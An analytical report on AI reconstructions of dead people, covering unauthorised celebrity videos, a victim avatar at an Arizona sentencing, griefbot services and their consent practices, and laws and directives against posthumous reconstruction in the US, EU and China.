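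In early 2021, Concordia University in Canada was still using recorded lectures by the art historian François-Marc Gagnon. A student emailed him a question, got no reply, and discovered that his funeral had taken place two years earlier. Karl Marx used the phrase "dead labour" for the machinery, tools and infrastructure that earlier generations built and the living still profit from. An essay published by the University of Helsinki applies it to the records people leave behind. The phrase fits Gagnon's lectures because the university went on benefiting after his death from work he had done himself.

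The phrase fits less well when someone generates a video of Whitney Houston singing "Bohemian Rhapsody". The program may have learned from her recordings, so the video may contain some of her past work, but she never gave that performance. Taking her voice and face is closer to using someone's property without permission than to forcing them to work.

Unpaid workers are owed wages, but a dead person's family may want the use to stop, whatever anyone pays. After the singer Coco Lee died in 2023, her family and estate demanded the removal of an AI video of her and accused its maker of exploiting her image "to sell AI services". According to Conventus Law, the maker took credit for the video as an "expression of love" and had made it for free and labelled it as AI-generated. Even if he earned nothing from it, he had not asked the family for permission.

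Media scholars already speak of "digital labour" when platforms profit from what living users post, though few users think of themselves as working. "Spectral labour" makes sense as an extension of that term, and it draws attention to who receives the money. A reconstruction would literally be working only if it were conscious.

### Dead stars

In March 2024 an AI video showed Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer who killed himself in 2016, telling his fans and parents that he was "not really gone" and had retired to live in peace. On 16 March his father, Qiao Kangqiang, said the maker had not asked the family. He wanted all such videos taken off the internet. South China Morning Post's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger's digital version of late son* reports that his request drew 220 million views on the social network Weibo. The maker deleted every celebrity video from their account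 that day and promised not to post any more.

Spitale and Germani attribute the avatar to fans, but the newspaper describes a business. The same account, on Douyin (the mainland Chinese version of TikTok), kept recruiting students and offering to "resurrect" customers' relatives for 588 yuan ($83) a video. Several such accounts were using dead celebrities to advertise themselves.

The family of the actor Godfrey Gao, who died in 2019, threatened to sue people who had made videos of him, according to The World of Chinese (2024). The mother of Jiang Ge, a student murdered in Japan, protested that the makers of such videos don't know the dead or their relatives. These objections had limited effect, as Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI* found many similar videos still online after Qiao's had gone.

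Producers with larger budgets had been staging dead singers for years. BASE Hologram sent Whitney Houston's likeness on a three-year world tour. On Israel's Independence Day in 2023, a television production had the likeness of Ofra Haza, a singer who died in 2000, perform a modern hit by the pop star Noa Kirel as a duet with Kirel. The Jerusalem Post describes this as both homage and a profitable spectacle, but does not report who authorised it.

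Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, cite such concerts as evidence that the dead "can be made productive". Cheap AI tools have since let anyone make the dead perform, and one online video turns Queen Elizabeth II into a rapper. Divon and Pentzold put concerts and clips in the same mode, but families have a much better chance of refusing a concert. A touring company needs venues, sponsors and publicity, so an estate can find out about a tour and object before it opens. Relatives usually learn about a clip only once it is circulating, as Qiao's father did when a family member told him.

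### Victims in court and in politics

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, during a road rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. In Arizona, victims' families can address the judge before sentencing, and Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to work out what to say. She decided to write a statement for her brother as well.

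ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* describes how Wales's husband and a friend made the video. They took the voice from a clip of Pelkey and the likeness from a single photograph, editing out his glasses and trimming his beard. At the hearing in May 2025, the avatar said it was an AI recreation and told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could probably have been friends.

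The judge, Todd Lang, said he "loved that AI". He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, though the prosecution had asked for nine, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). Wales later told a reporter that she had meant to sway the judge (Gault, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026). She argued that families have only a two-hour hearing to convey a whole life.

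On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence but upheld the conviction. The judges compared the video with photographs in an earlier murder case, which showed a dead policeman's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to prejudicing the judge, but unlike the video, they recorded something that happened. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* quotes the court's view that the thoughts expressed in the video came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister". Prosecutors have appealed to the state's Supreme Court.

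At a Harvard event in October 2026, Wales said she had not scripted the avatar to forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother, Pelkey, would have. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that for the same reason she did not have it ask for any particular sentence. But the avatar did say, "I believe in forgiveness, and a God who forgives." Lang then spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas".

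The judge therefore credited Pelkey with a decision that the scriptwriter says she had left out. He made this mistake even though she had written the script carefully and the recreation was labelled. He also knew that he was watching a recreation, and he told the family they had let Pelkey speak from the heart "as you saw it".

It is harder to say how much the video lengthened the sentence. Nine or ten relatives and friends also spoke at the hearing, dozens more sent letters, and the family wanted the maximum. A message about forgiveness seems unlikely to lengthen a sentence, unless it works by making the victim more likeable. The appeals court concluded that the video clearly affected the judge. If its ruling stands, the same judge, Lang, will sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales says she is prepared to read the avatar's script aloud herself. That would be close to a test of the same words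 without the likeness, except that Lang has already seen the video.

A gunman killed Joaquin Oliver, 17, at his high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His father, Manuel, developed an avatar of him to draw attention to school shootings, and the journalist Jim Acosta published an interview with it on 4 August 2025. According to Freethink's *AI deadbots can keep "you" around after death*, the avatar gave glitchy replies and asked Acosta strange questions, and one critic called the interview a "grotesque puppet show". Manuel Oliver also spends hours talking to the avatar at home, and his wife loves to hear it call her "Mommy".

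Nobody was better placed than his parents to guess what he would have wanted. But the boy never had the chance to approve the arguments the avatar makes on his behalf, so using it goes further than displaying his photograph at a rally.

During the war between Israel and Hamas, families made videos of dead soldiers and police officers, often using WhatsApp voice notes. The likenesses express love and share last wishes, and some also praise the cause and the sacrifice. The Jerusalem Post raises the problem that relatives are speaking for people who can no longer state their own beliefs. A video praising the cause would make a soldier who died doubting the war look as certain as one who believed in it.

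The newspaper and the press release both raise the question of what happens when an AI resurrects someone like Charlie Kirk, the murdered American activist, to keep spreading his ideas. Neither identifies a particular message, who made it or what his family thought of it, so on that evidence Kirk's posthumous messages illustrate a concern but are not yet a documented case.

### Advertisements, courses and dead employees

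In October 2025 a Chinese tea company published an AI video in which Zhang Tianfu, a tea expert who had died eight years earlier, endorsed its products. His son had authorised it. His widow objected, the family threatened legal action, and the authorities summoned the company. This account comes from machine-written summaries of press reports in the OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025), so its details are less reliable than its general outline.

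An Israeli hamburger advertisement used the likeness of the late actor Yehuda Barkan with his family's approval. The tea case makes such approval harder to interpret, because a company can find the one relative who agrees and report that the family consented, even when the relative who knew the dead person best objects.

*Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites a *Legal Daily* investigation that linked the Chinese celebrity videos to a wider market, including paid training in making them. Sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, charged as little as 10 yuan (about $1.40) to animate a photograph, and more to add speech. A maker who runs courses can use a video of a dead singer as an advertisement, and so profit from him without selling any videos.

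Cases of an employer using a dead person's records to do work are rarer, and most turn out to fall short of that.

| Case | What it involved | Deployed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime | A clone trained on his voice and video recordings gave a speech months after he died (Spitale and Germani) | Deployed, for a speech |
| François-Marc Gagnon | Students took a course from his recorded lectures (University of Helsinki) | Deployed, but recordings only |
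| Chief executives | The entrepreneur Hossein Rahnama described avatars that would advise companies after their subjects' deaths (University of Helsinki) | In development in 2018 |
| Amazon's Alexa | A dead grandmother's voice, cloned from under a minute of audio, read a child a story (University of Helsinki) | Shown at a conference in 2022 |
| Meta | A language model would continue a dead user's posts and chats | Proposed in a patent filed in 2023 |

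None of these is an agent that does a dead employee's job. SenseTime's clone of its founder comes nearest, but it addressed an audience, a task that relies on the founder's name and face. In RichieBot, a general model does the work. This fits the wage model's conclusion that a firm would rarely need the dead for their skills.

Meta's patent has attracted the most alarm. It describes a system that would let people chat with a dead friend's Facebook or Instagram account. Meta says it has "no plans to move forward with this example", and companies patent many things they never build. Divon still saw the proposal as a possible turning point, as he explains in 404 Media's *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*. Families, advocacy groups, museums and start-ups had made most of the imitations he studied, one at a time and for a particular purpose. A platform could make one for every user who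 died, and might treat people who had never considered the question as having agreed because they hadn't changed a setting.

### Relatives and the people they imitate

Private reconstructions differ most in what the dead person knew about them. Shi and DiFranzo compare the Qiao videos with three private projects.

James Vlahos began recording his father, John, after John was diagnosed with a terminal illness. He turned about twelve hour-long interviews, some 200 pages of transcript, into a program called "Dadbot". It matched a user's questions to replies, stories, songs and recordings that he had arranged in advance. Dadbot sometimes had no answer, which Shi and DiFranzo consider a strength because the gap shows where John's own record ends.

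Michael Bommer, who also had terminal cancer, worked with the company Eternos on an interactive version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases so it could speak in his voice, and he answered questions about his life and views. Language models let it say new things. His consent puts the project outside the definition of spectral labour, even though a company provided the service. His wife was unsure whether she would use it after his death. According to a German report, she would own it and could delete it.

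Joshua Barbeau used Project December to imitate Jessica Pereira, who left no documented permission. He had her messages and knew her well, which made him a good judge of the likeness but didn't mean she had consented. Shi and DiFranzo found no record of her family objecting, and they rightly don't treat that as approval.

Commercial services seldom check. Shi and DiFranzo audited the public pages of 93 products that make memorials of the dead or could supply the voices and personas for them. Only 14 emphasised recordings or profiles that people make of themselves while alive. In 53 the service took the uploader's word, and in another 12 it was unclear whether anyone verified the person represented. (The total includes 17 services for pets, which can't agree to anything.)

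Unlike these users, an 80-year-old woman in Shandong, in eastern China, did not know that the person she was talking to was dead. Her only son had died in a car accident, and because she had a weak heart, her family hid it from her and hired a technician, Zhang Zewei. According to CGTN (2026), Zhang video-called her while software replaced his face and voice with the son's. She asked when he would come home, and Zhang, speaking as the son, promised to return and look after her. The calls were still going on more than a year after the accident. Zhang posted a video about the project in July 2023, and says that the woman has since died and that the family gave him permission to tell the story.

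People online disagreed about whether Zhang's calls were compassionate or cruel. They are the clearest recorded case of someone using a reconstruction to control what a relative believes. A criminal could make similar calls in a dead person's voice to ask for money, either by learning of the death before the family did or by finding someone too isolated to hear of it.

### Cruel and criminal uses

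Some videos of murder victims come closest to deliberate cruelty. Divon and Pentzold describe one in which the likeness of a woman who was raped and murdered in Tanzania warns others not to travel alone. In another, a woman's likeness tells how her husband killed her. The makers present these videos as warnings, and some viewers may take useful advice from them. But the first woman might have preferred to address the men who attack women, and the second video makes the woman's likeness recount her own killing every time it plays. The likenesses feel nothing, so the women's relatives are the people most likely to suffer, and Divon and Pentzold don't say whether anyone consulted them.

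CGTN lists fraud, extortion and coercion as risks of a cloned voice but gives no example involving someone who has died. Neither Divon and Pentzold's essay nor Shi and DiFranzo's study describes anyone making sexual images of a dead person or using an imitation to harass the bereaved. The only conversational imitation of a murder victim among these cases is of Joaquin Oliver, and his father made it.

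A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that such abuse is rare. Blackmailers and harassers don't announce what they do, and a victim's family may not want the material reported. An audit of companies' public pages would miss these uses too, because no provider advertises them. The tools are the same ones that Taobao sellers offer for a few yuan.

The recorded cases involve a good deal of indifference to the dead. The maker of the Qiao video probably wanted customers and had nothing against the singer. Hostile revival covers indifference as well as malice, so a weak form of it, using imitations of the dead, is already a small business.

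### What collections of cases miss

A collection of cases can show that something has happened, but not how often. Divon and Pentzold's abstract gives 50 cases, the press release more than 50, and their essay more than 70, perhaps because they gathered more than they analysed. The press release also calls everyday revival the fastest-growing mode, but a set of examples gathered for comparison can't support that, because measuring growth requires counting the same thing in the same way at two times.

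A collection of this size also could not rule out serious abuse. If about 6 per cent of all reconstructions were fraudulent, a random sample of 50 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. And these samples are far from random, because cases become known when somebody advertises them or complains. The Shandong calls would have stayed secret if Zhang had not wanted to publicise his work.

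Dead people with living, prominent or determined relatives are therefore overrepresented. An employer who used the likeness of a man with no family might never appear in any study, because he would have no relatives to protest. Shi and DiFranzo also searched mainly in English and excluded products known only from news reports. They tested none of the services, and one person did most of the coding.

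Every case here involves an imitation, so none is evidence about whether a conscious reconstruction is possible or what it would feel. The cases are also a poor guide to how people would treat one, because Zhang, Wales and the sellers on Taobao had good reason to think that nothing they made could be hurt. Some of them might have refused to make it if they had thought it could be.

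## Laws, directives and company policies against unwanted reconstruction

Qiao Renliang's father complained in public, and the maker of the video of his son deleted it the same day. Few families can attract that much attention, and few have anything the dead person wrote about being reconstructed. A do-not-reconstruct directive is a statement someone makes while alive to forbid anyone from reconstructing them after death, and it would give families written evidence of that person's wishes. According to Shi and DiFranzo, Edina Harbinja and colleagues proposed an enforceable version in 2023, a "do not bot me" clause.

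None of the laws discussed here explicitly provides for such a clause, so its legal force depends on general rules about wills, property, contracts and data. At the Harvard event that O'Grady reported, Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School called this area of law "deeply unsettled terrain". It isn't clear what a daughter may do with recordings of her father that she already owns.

### Forms a refusal can take

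A person can refuse reconstruction in a will, and the executor, who carries out the will, has to follow its valid instructions. But a will mainly distributes property, so a court may treat a ban on imitating someone as a non-binding wish. A son may also have given his father's messages to a chatbot before anyone reads the will, and an executor's work usually ends within a few years, while somebody could build a reconstruction thirty years later. A separate letter to the executor is easier to find and update, but it generally has less legal force.

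A platform setting would work faster. Google and Facebook already let users choose in advance what happens to their accounts when they die, such as deletion, and either company could add an option to forbid imitation and apply it automatically. The setting would bind only that company, though, and would not cover messages that relatives had saved on their own phones.

A registry of people who refuse to be reconstructed could reach many companies at once, like the do-not-call lists for telephone sales. Anyone could enter a refusal, and a griefbot service would search the registry before accepting a dead person's voice or letters. Because many people share a name, the registry would have to hold birth dates or identity numbers without exposing them. A law would also have to require services to check the registry.

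A usable directive of any form has to settle questions that its author won't be around to answer. It should state whether the ban covers private use by a grieving wife as well as advertisements, and text as well as voice and pictures. It should also name someone who can object and go to court, and specify whether anyone may make exceptions and what should happen to a reconstruction that already exists.

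People who want to allow one reconstruction and forbid the rest need to be just as specific. Shi and DiFranzo point out that Michael Bommer clearly authorised the system that imitates him, but its models could change after he died and he couldn't approve every change. Some providers want such changes. Muldoon reports that the chief executive of You, Only Virtual, an American griefbot company, thinks an imitation that can't respond to new information isn't an authentic version of the person. A directive that permits a griefbot could therefore limit it to the recorded material or to one named provider, or set an end date.

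### A specimen and its weak points

A short directive might read:

> After my death, nobody may build or run a computer system that speaks, writes, appears or behaves as me, in public or in private. This covers text, voice, pictures and any program made from my brain. It does not cover playing or quoting what I really said. I leave all rights in my name, voice and likeness to my friend Nora Lind, or to Paul Lind if she cannot act. She may refuse, demand removal and sue. She may not give permission, and neither may my family. Nothing a reconstruction of me says counts as my permission. Anyone who breaks this rule loses whatever I have left them. If a reconstruction already exists, Nora must have it shut down, unless there is good reason to think it can suffer. In that case she should ask a court to protect it. This replaces anything I signed earlier.

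The words "behaves as me" are vague and might cover a firm's email assistant that picked up the author's habits from old office messages, or a comedian's computer-made impression of him. Stricter wording wouldn't help much against the comedian, because likeness laws commonly exempt satire and biography, and a private document can't remove those exemptions.

Leaving the rights to Nora is the strongest part of the document, but it works only where such rights exist, and a man whose face never had commercial value may have none to leave. Nora could also change her mind and sell a licence to a film company. Nobody else named in the document would have clear authority to sue her, so a careful author might give a charity the power to object.

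The threat of disinheritance matters only to people who stand to inherit. A nephew who receives nothing can ignore it, and an executor who has already paid out the money would struggle to recover it.

The last sentence of the specimen is wrong about contracts. If the author once signed his likeness over to a studio, he can't cancel that agreement on his own.

The instruction about a reconstruction that can suffer leaves Nora with a question that nobody knows how to answer, and no court has rules for such a case. Omitting the instruction would still be worse. The author can refuse to be imitated, but if the reconstruction were conscious, an order to shut it down would end someone else's life.

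### American law and the value of a famous face

American legal protection of a person's image after death grew out of disputes over money. In 1979 a court ruled in a case involving the heirs of Bela Lugosi, the actor who played Dracula, and some readers took the ruling to mean that a celebrity's control of his image ended at death. California's legislature responded in 1984 by creating a right that heirs could own. The right lasted for 50 years after death, and the legislature extended it to 70 in 1999. This history comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), which also quotes the US Supreme Court's 1977 view that the state's interest in such rights has "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation".

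That origin explains the main limit of AB 1836, California's September 2024 law on digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or looks. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), the law protects only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. Anyone who makes or distributes a digital replica of such a person in a film or sound recording without consent owes the greater of $10,000 or the actual damages.

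A private person's refusal to be reconstructed therefore legally binds hardly anyone in California. The words "because of" might help the family of a murder victim who became famous through the crime, if they could show that the likeness had commercial value. The law doesn't cover text-only griefbots such as Project December, even when they imitate a celebrity, because a digital replica has to reproduce a voice or a visible likeness. The law also exempts news, satire, scholarship, political campaigns, and biographical drama that doesn't pose as an authentic recording.

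Someone famous enough to qualify can use a will to leave the right of consent to anyone. If the will does not mention the right, it goes to whoever receives the remainder of the estate. If no will passes it on, a surviving spouse takes half and the children or grandchildren share the other half. Permission must come from people who together hold more than half of the right. Under that rule, the son of the tea expert Zhang Tianfu could not have authorised the advertisement over the widow's objection.

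California's list of heirs doesn't include siblings. If someone dies with no spouse, descendants or living parents and has left the right to nobody, the right ends. The unionist without a family would lose his protection this way unless he had named someone like Nora. Even she couldn't claim damages for anything that happened before she registered her claim with the state.

AB 2602, a companion law that is now part of the state's labour code, protects living people from signing away too many rights to their digital replicas. Under the text in Public.law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause in a work contract is unenforceable for new performances by a digital replica if the replica would replace work the person would have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.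 An actor who agreed to "all uses in all media" without such representation might not be bound by that clause.

This matters for dead people because AB 1836 leaves intact any contract in which a person assigned these rights while alive. It is unclear whether an actor's heirs could use AB 2602 to escape such a contract, since that law covers replicas that replace work the actor would otherwise have done in person, and a dead actor couldn't have done any. New York has a similar contract law, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, notes that it covers only contracts signed or modified from 2025 onwards.

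New York also protects some of the dead directly. Ochoa, in *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, explains that the right lasts 40 years and covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021, lived in New York and, as in California, had a likeness with commercial value. The rules on digital replicas are narrower and protect only people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living.

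New York tightened its rules with an amendment that Mondaq, a legal news site, dates to 11 December 2025. Producers could previously use a dead performer's replica without permission if the credits stated conspicuously that nobody had authorised it. The bill (New York State Senate, 2025) removed that defence. It also requires an online service that sells or displays a replica to remove it once the rights holder gives notice. Users of a replica are liable only if they know it is unauthorised, so heirs have good reason to write to a company early.

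The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would be the first of these American laws to protect everyone's voice and likeness, famous or not. It has come before Congress in four versions in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced, and it reached the Senate's calendar six days later, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026).

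Under the bill, people could license the right during their lifetime but not sell it, and it would pass to others at death. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) gives its maximum length as 70 years after death. Under the U.S. Congress text reported to the Senate, the right would initially last ten years. The holder could renew it for five years at a time, but only by showing authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the previous two years.

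This rule works against people who wanted no use at all. If a singer and a schoolteacher both died in 2030, the singer's estate could keep the right until 2100 by licensing a hologram show every few years. The teacher's daughter, who refused every request because her mother had asked her to, would lose it in 2040. She might save it by authorising a public showing of old recordings, if a court counted that as use. Otherwise she could keep the power to block imitations only by licensing one, against her mother's wishes.

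Federal law is stricter about sexual images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute some intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Defiance Act, which would let victims sue, passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had still not voted on it that November, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Both measures depend on a complaint, and it is doubtful how far relatives could make one for a dead woman.

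The false confession that the unionist's employer published would be harder to stop than an advertisement, because it isn't used to sell anything and American courts generally don't allow anyone to sue for libel on behalf of the dead.

### Europe and China

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union rights to see and delete the personal data organisations hold about them. Its recital 27 excludes the dead but allows each member state to make its own rules about their data. Nowaczyk-Basińska, writing before the EU adopted its AI Act, concluded that a company could legally create an avatar of a dead person without that person's explicit consent. She and Hollanek wanted the EU to classify griefbots as high-risk systems and to require consent from both the person imitated and the user. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include griefbots. The Act requires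 some synthetic content to be labelled, so a widow would know that she is talking to a machine, but the labelling rule doesn't require her husband's consent to the imitation.

France comes closest to recognising a directive against reconstruction. Since 2016, people have been able to leave instructions on whether organisations should keep, erase or pass on their data after death, and to name someone to carry these out. They can lodge the instructions with the company holding the data, and its terms of service can't take away this right. The instructions don't cover imitation, but a company that has erased someone's messages can't use them to build a chatbot.

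Spain and Italy let relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights, but people can forbid this before they die. Such a refusal binds the family more directly than any of the American laws, because a son who can't get his father's account from the company has less material for a reconstruction. He can still use what is already on his phone, since the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity.

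Danish law extends the GDPR's rules to a person's data for ten years after death. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending the copyright act to give everyone a right against realistic digital imitations of their looks and voice, lasting until 50 years after death. The amendment would forbid making such imitations available to the public, so it would cover the tea company's advertisement but not a griefbot that a widow kept on her own phone.

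Throughout the EU, living people's data rights can partly protect the dead. A dead person's message history includes replies from friends, who can object to a company's use of their own data. This protection is incidental and applies only where the company has kept the replies.

Under article 994 of China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. If none of them are alive, other close relatives can sue. The article doesn't require commercial value or set a fixed time limit, so the protection lasts as long as a close relative is alive. Unlike California, China doesn't seem to require a majority of the heirs to agree, which would have helped Zhang Tianfu's widow.

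China's rules on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Muldoon, writing when they were still a proposal, names Xingye, the platform on which Roro made a chatbot of her mother, as one of the things that prompted them. The rules are meant to limit emotional harm to users. A December 2025 draft would have banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, but it is unclear whether the ban would have covered the calls to the woman in Shandong, because a person spoke the words. The rules may well protect mourners from some manipulation, but they do not address a dead person's refusal to be reconstructed.

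| Law or proposal | Who it protects | How long after death | Against what | Does a private person's refusal bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1836 | People whose likeness had commercial value | 70 years | Advertising; realistic replicas in films and recordings | Rarely |
| California, AB 2602 | Living people under work contracts | Unclear | Vague replica clauses | No, but it can cancel a careless permission |
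| New York | Residents whose likeness had commercial value; performers only, for replicas | 40 years | Advertising; realistic replicas | Rarely |
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Everyone | 10 years, or up to 70 with continued use | Unauthorised realistic replicas | Yes, if the heirs enforce it |
| GDPR | The living | None | Misuse of personal data | No |
| France | Everyone | No fixed term | Keeping or sharing data against instructions | Yes, companies that hold the data |
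| Denmark, data law | Everyone | 10 years | Misuse of personal data | Partly, through the regulator |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Everyone | 50 years | Publishing realistic imitations | Yes, if someone enforces it |
| China, Civil Code | Everyone | While close relatives live | Misuse of likeness, reputation or privacy | Only if relatives sue |
| China, 2026 rules | Users of human-like AI services | None | Emotional harm to users | No |

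### What companies tell outsiders

A directive also needs a company process to receive it, and most companies don't make one easy to find. Shi and DiFranzo audited 93 services and called public information "thin" if it was missing, ambiguous or too general for an outsider to work out what would happen. Information was thin on consent or authority for 82 services, on objection or redress for 82, and on deletion or export for 77.

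Of the 82 services, 64 offered some way to send an objection, with 52 providing a general reporting form and 12 a contact address. The remaining 18 offered no visible route. Someone holding a directive could send it to most of the companies, but would have to guess who would read it, what proof they would want, and whether the imitation would stay active in the meantime. Another 11 services described a clearer procedure for removing impersonations.

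Of the 93 services, 53 require the user to request deletion and 16 let the user delete the account. In the remaining 24, the method was unclear or absent. These options are for customers, and a dead person's friend is usually not a customer.

Only 53 of the services specifically concern dead people, and 51 of those were thin on consent. The 51 include all 24 static memorial pages, which display photographs and stories and can't invent new speech. Of the other 29 services, which matter most here, 27 were thin on consent.

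The search was mainly in English, so the results are weak evidence about China. Nobody measured whether a second coder would have agreed with the first. The audit also covered only public pages, so a company with a strict private procedure would still count as thin on consent. To check the effect of their least certain judgements, Shi and DiFranzo removed 20 services with poor documentation. Of the other 73, 64 were thin on consent, the same 88 per cent as before.

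Public pages still matter despite these limits, because a sister without an account can't see anything else. Shi and DiFranzo propose that every reconstruction carry a record of who made it, from what, and on whose authority. A relative or friend with a plausible claim could then demand a review and get a reasoned answer, and the company might pause the voice during the review. They don't want every objector to have a veto. A directive would make such reviews easier, since the reviewer could weigh the dead person's own words against a customer's claim that the person wouldn't have minded.

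### Against a company, a relative and an enemy

The measures work best against a company that intends to obey the law. Such a company will check a registry if required, answer Nora's letter, and take legal advice before using a dead actress in a film. But it can still do whatever the law allows. If the unionist's employer sells tractors in California, he can argue that a mechanic's face had no commercial value when the man died, and the directive gives a court little basis for rejecting that argument.

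Some companies will also break the law if they expect to earn more than the penalty. Suppose a studio expects to earn $5 million from a replica of a dead actress who had forbidden it, and a friend of hers holds the rights. Because the friend never meant to sell a licence, she would struggle to prove that she lost any money, and under AB 1836 the studio might owe her only the minimum of $10,000. She could still seek other remedies, and a judge might stop the film. New York's law deters companies better because the rights holder can also claim the profits, and courts can add punitive damages.

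Directives are harder to enforce against relatives. In most of these systems relatives hold the power to consent, so the person who wants to ignore the directive may be the one with authority to enforce it. That is the reason to name a friend instead. But Nora can't act against a chatbot she doesn't know about, and a son may use one alone at night. In the United States, she would probably have no claim against him anyway if his mother wasn't famous. The service is also unlikely to stop him, since most take the customer's word.

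A directive can still influence a relative who isn't afraid of being sued. Answers in the Catherine experiment suggest that many people who would build a griefbot of their mother if she had said nothing about it wouldn't if she had objected. The directive only works on someone who has read it and cares what she wanted. A lonely son may decide that she didn't understand how much he would miss her.

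A directive has no direct force against a hostile agent that no court can reach. An anonymous blackmailer won't search a registry, and a regime that punishes dead heretics writes its own laws. Even where courts can act, the protection expires. For someone who dies in December 2026, New York's right would run out in 2066 and California's in 2096, possibly before any machine can build a conscious reconstruction. These laws only protect the dead person's likeness or data, or the heirs' income, and none of them forbids hurting the reconstruction.

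Laws against unwanted reconstruction can limit even people who break them, because they affect which tools and files exist. A blackmailer today uses commercial voice tools and files that somebody else collected. If griefbot companies had to check consent, they would hold fewer complete portraits of people who had refused, so a thief would have less to steal. There is some evidence that companies change their products in response to rules. In July 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported, in "ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom", that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing features before the new rules took effect.

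The reply has limits because no service can control a language model that runs on a home computer, and most traces exist for reasons unrelated to griefbots, such as email storage and advertising. Laws can also make the problem worse. A right that heirs can sell gives them a motive to maintain recordings, scans and voice models for seventy years, and the renewal rule in the NO FAKES Act would reward them for using these. Some of the best-preserved material would then come from people whose families had every legal permission.

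Rules limiting how long companies keep a dead person's files would do more to prevent malicious revival than a ban that the perpetrator would ignore. If a griefbot company had to erase a dead woman's letters and voice model when her son stopped paying, a later owner would have nothing to revive her from, provided that the company erased every copy and she could not be rebuilt from material held elsewhere.

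## Tests of whether deleting data prevents reconstruction

Deleting a griefbot company's files does little to prevent reconstruction if someone can get the same letters elsewhere. Nobody appears to have tested deletion directly by having one team delete a volunteer's data and a second team try to imitate the volunteer from what is left. But researchers have reduced the data used for an imitation, taken names out of texts and tried to remove learned information from trained models, and these studies give a fair idea of what deletion can do.

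### Where traces are kept

Most traces exist in several places, and a person controls only some of them.

| Place | What it may hold | Can the person delete it? | Can an executor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own phones, computers and papers | Diaries, drafts, photographs, messages | Yes | Yes, with the passcodes |
| Email, social media and cloud accounts | Messages, posts, search history | Mostly | Often only by asking the company |
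| Backups | Older versions of all of these | Their own drives; companies' copies expire on the companies' schedule | Only the drives they find |
| Data brokers, which collect and sell personal records | Addresses, purchases, estimated income | On request, where the law allows it | Rarely |
| Other people's phones and mailboxes | The person's side of each conversation | No | No |
| Public archives | Court records, newspapers, saved web pages | Rarely | Rarely |
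| Trained models | Whatever training left in their parameters | No | No |

Collecting this material is easier than deleting it. Wellyanto and colleagues built their imitation of one author from 434,085 messages he had exchanged with 2,949 people on six services. He copied his Apple messages from a file on his Mac, exported WhatsApp chats from the app, and used the download pages that privacy law obliges platforms to offer. Anyone with his passwords could have done the same. Tinder and Hinge release only the messages that the user sent. If every service did that, a correspondent couldn't download the other person's messages, though they could still photograph the screen.

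In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple messages. Critics objected mainly that the people at the other end of those conversations get no notice and can't opt out. Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to notify the other person and honour a refusal. But the plugin reads a copy on the user's computer, where the platform can't enforce a refusal, and nobody can notify a correspondent who has died.

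### How little an imitation needs

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the revised version of their interview study, provides the best evidence on how much data has to be deleted. The researchers removed a random 80 per cent of the questions and answers from every participant's interview and ran the imitations again. The share of survey answers that matched the participant's own fell by only 2.3 percentage points, to 67.1 per cent, so the shortened interviews kept about three-quarters of the full interviews' advantage over demographic facts alone. Full transcripts averaged 6,491 words, so the remaining fifth was about 1,300 words.

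With a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript, the imitations scored 68.7 per cent, less than a point below their score with the full interview. Survey answers evidently depend on the facts of a life much more than on how the person talks about it. Somebody could therefore delete every word they ever wrote and still be imitated to this standard from a good summary by a sister. (A language model wrote the summaries in the experiment with the transcript in front of it, and a sister's memory would be patchier.)

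Imitations built from a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves scored 59.7 per cent, no better than imitations built from demographics. Giving every participant the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. Deleting a person's data can't push accuracy below about that level, because the most common answers come from knowledge about people in general. To reduce accuracy that far, a person would have to leave behind less information than a long letter contains.

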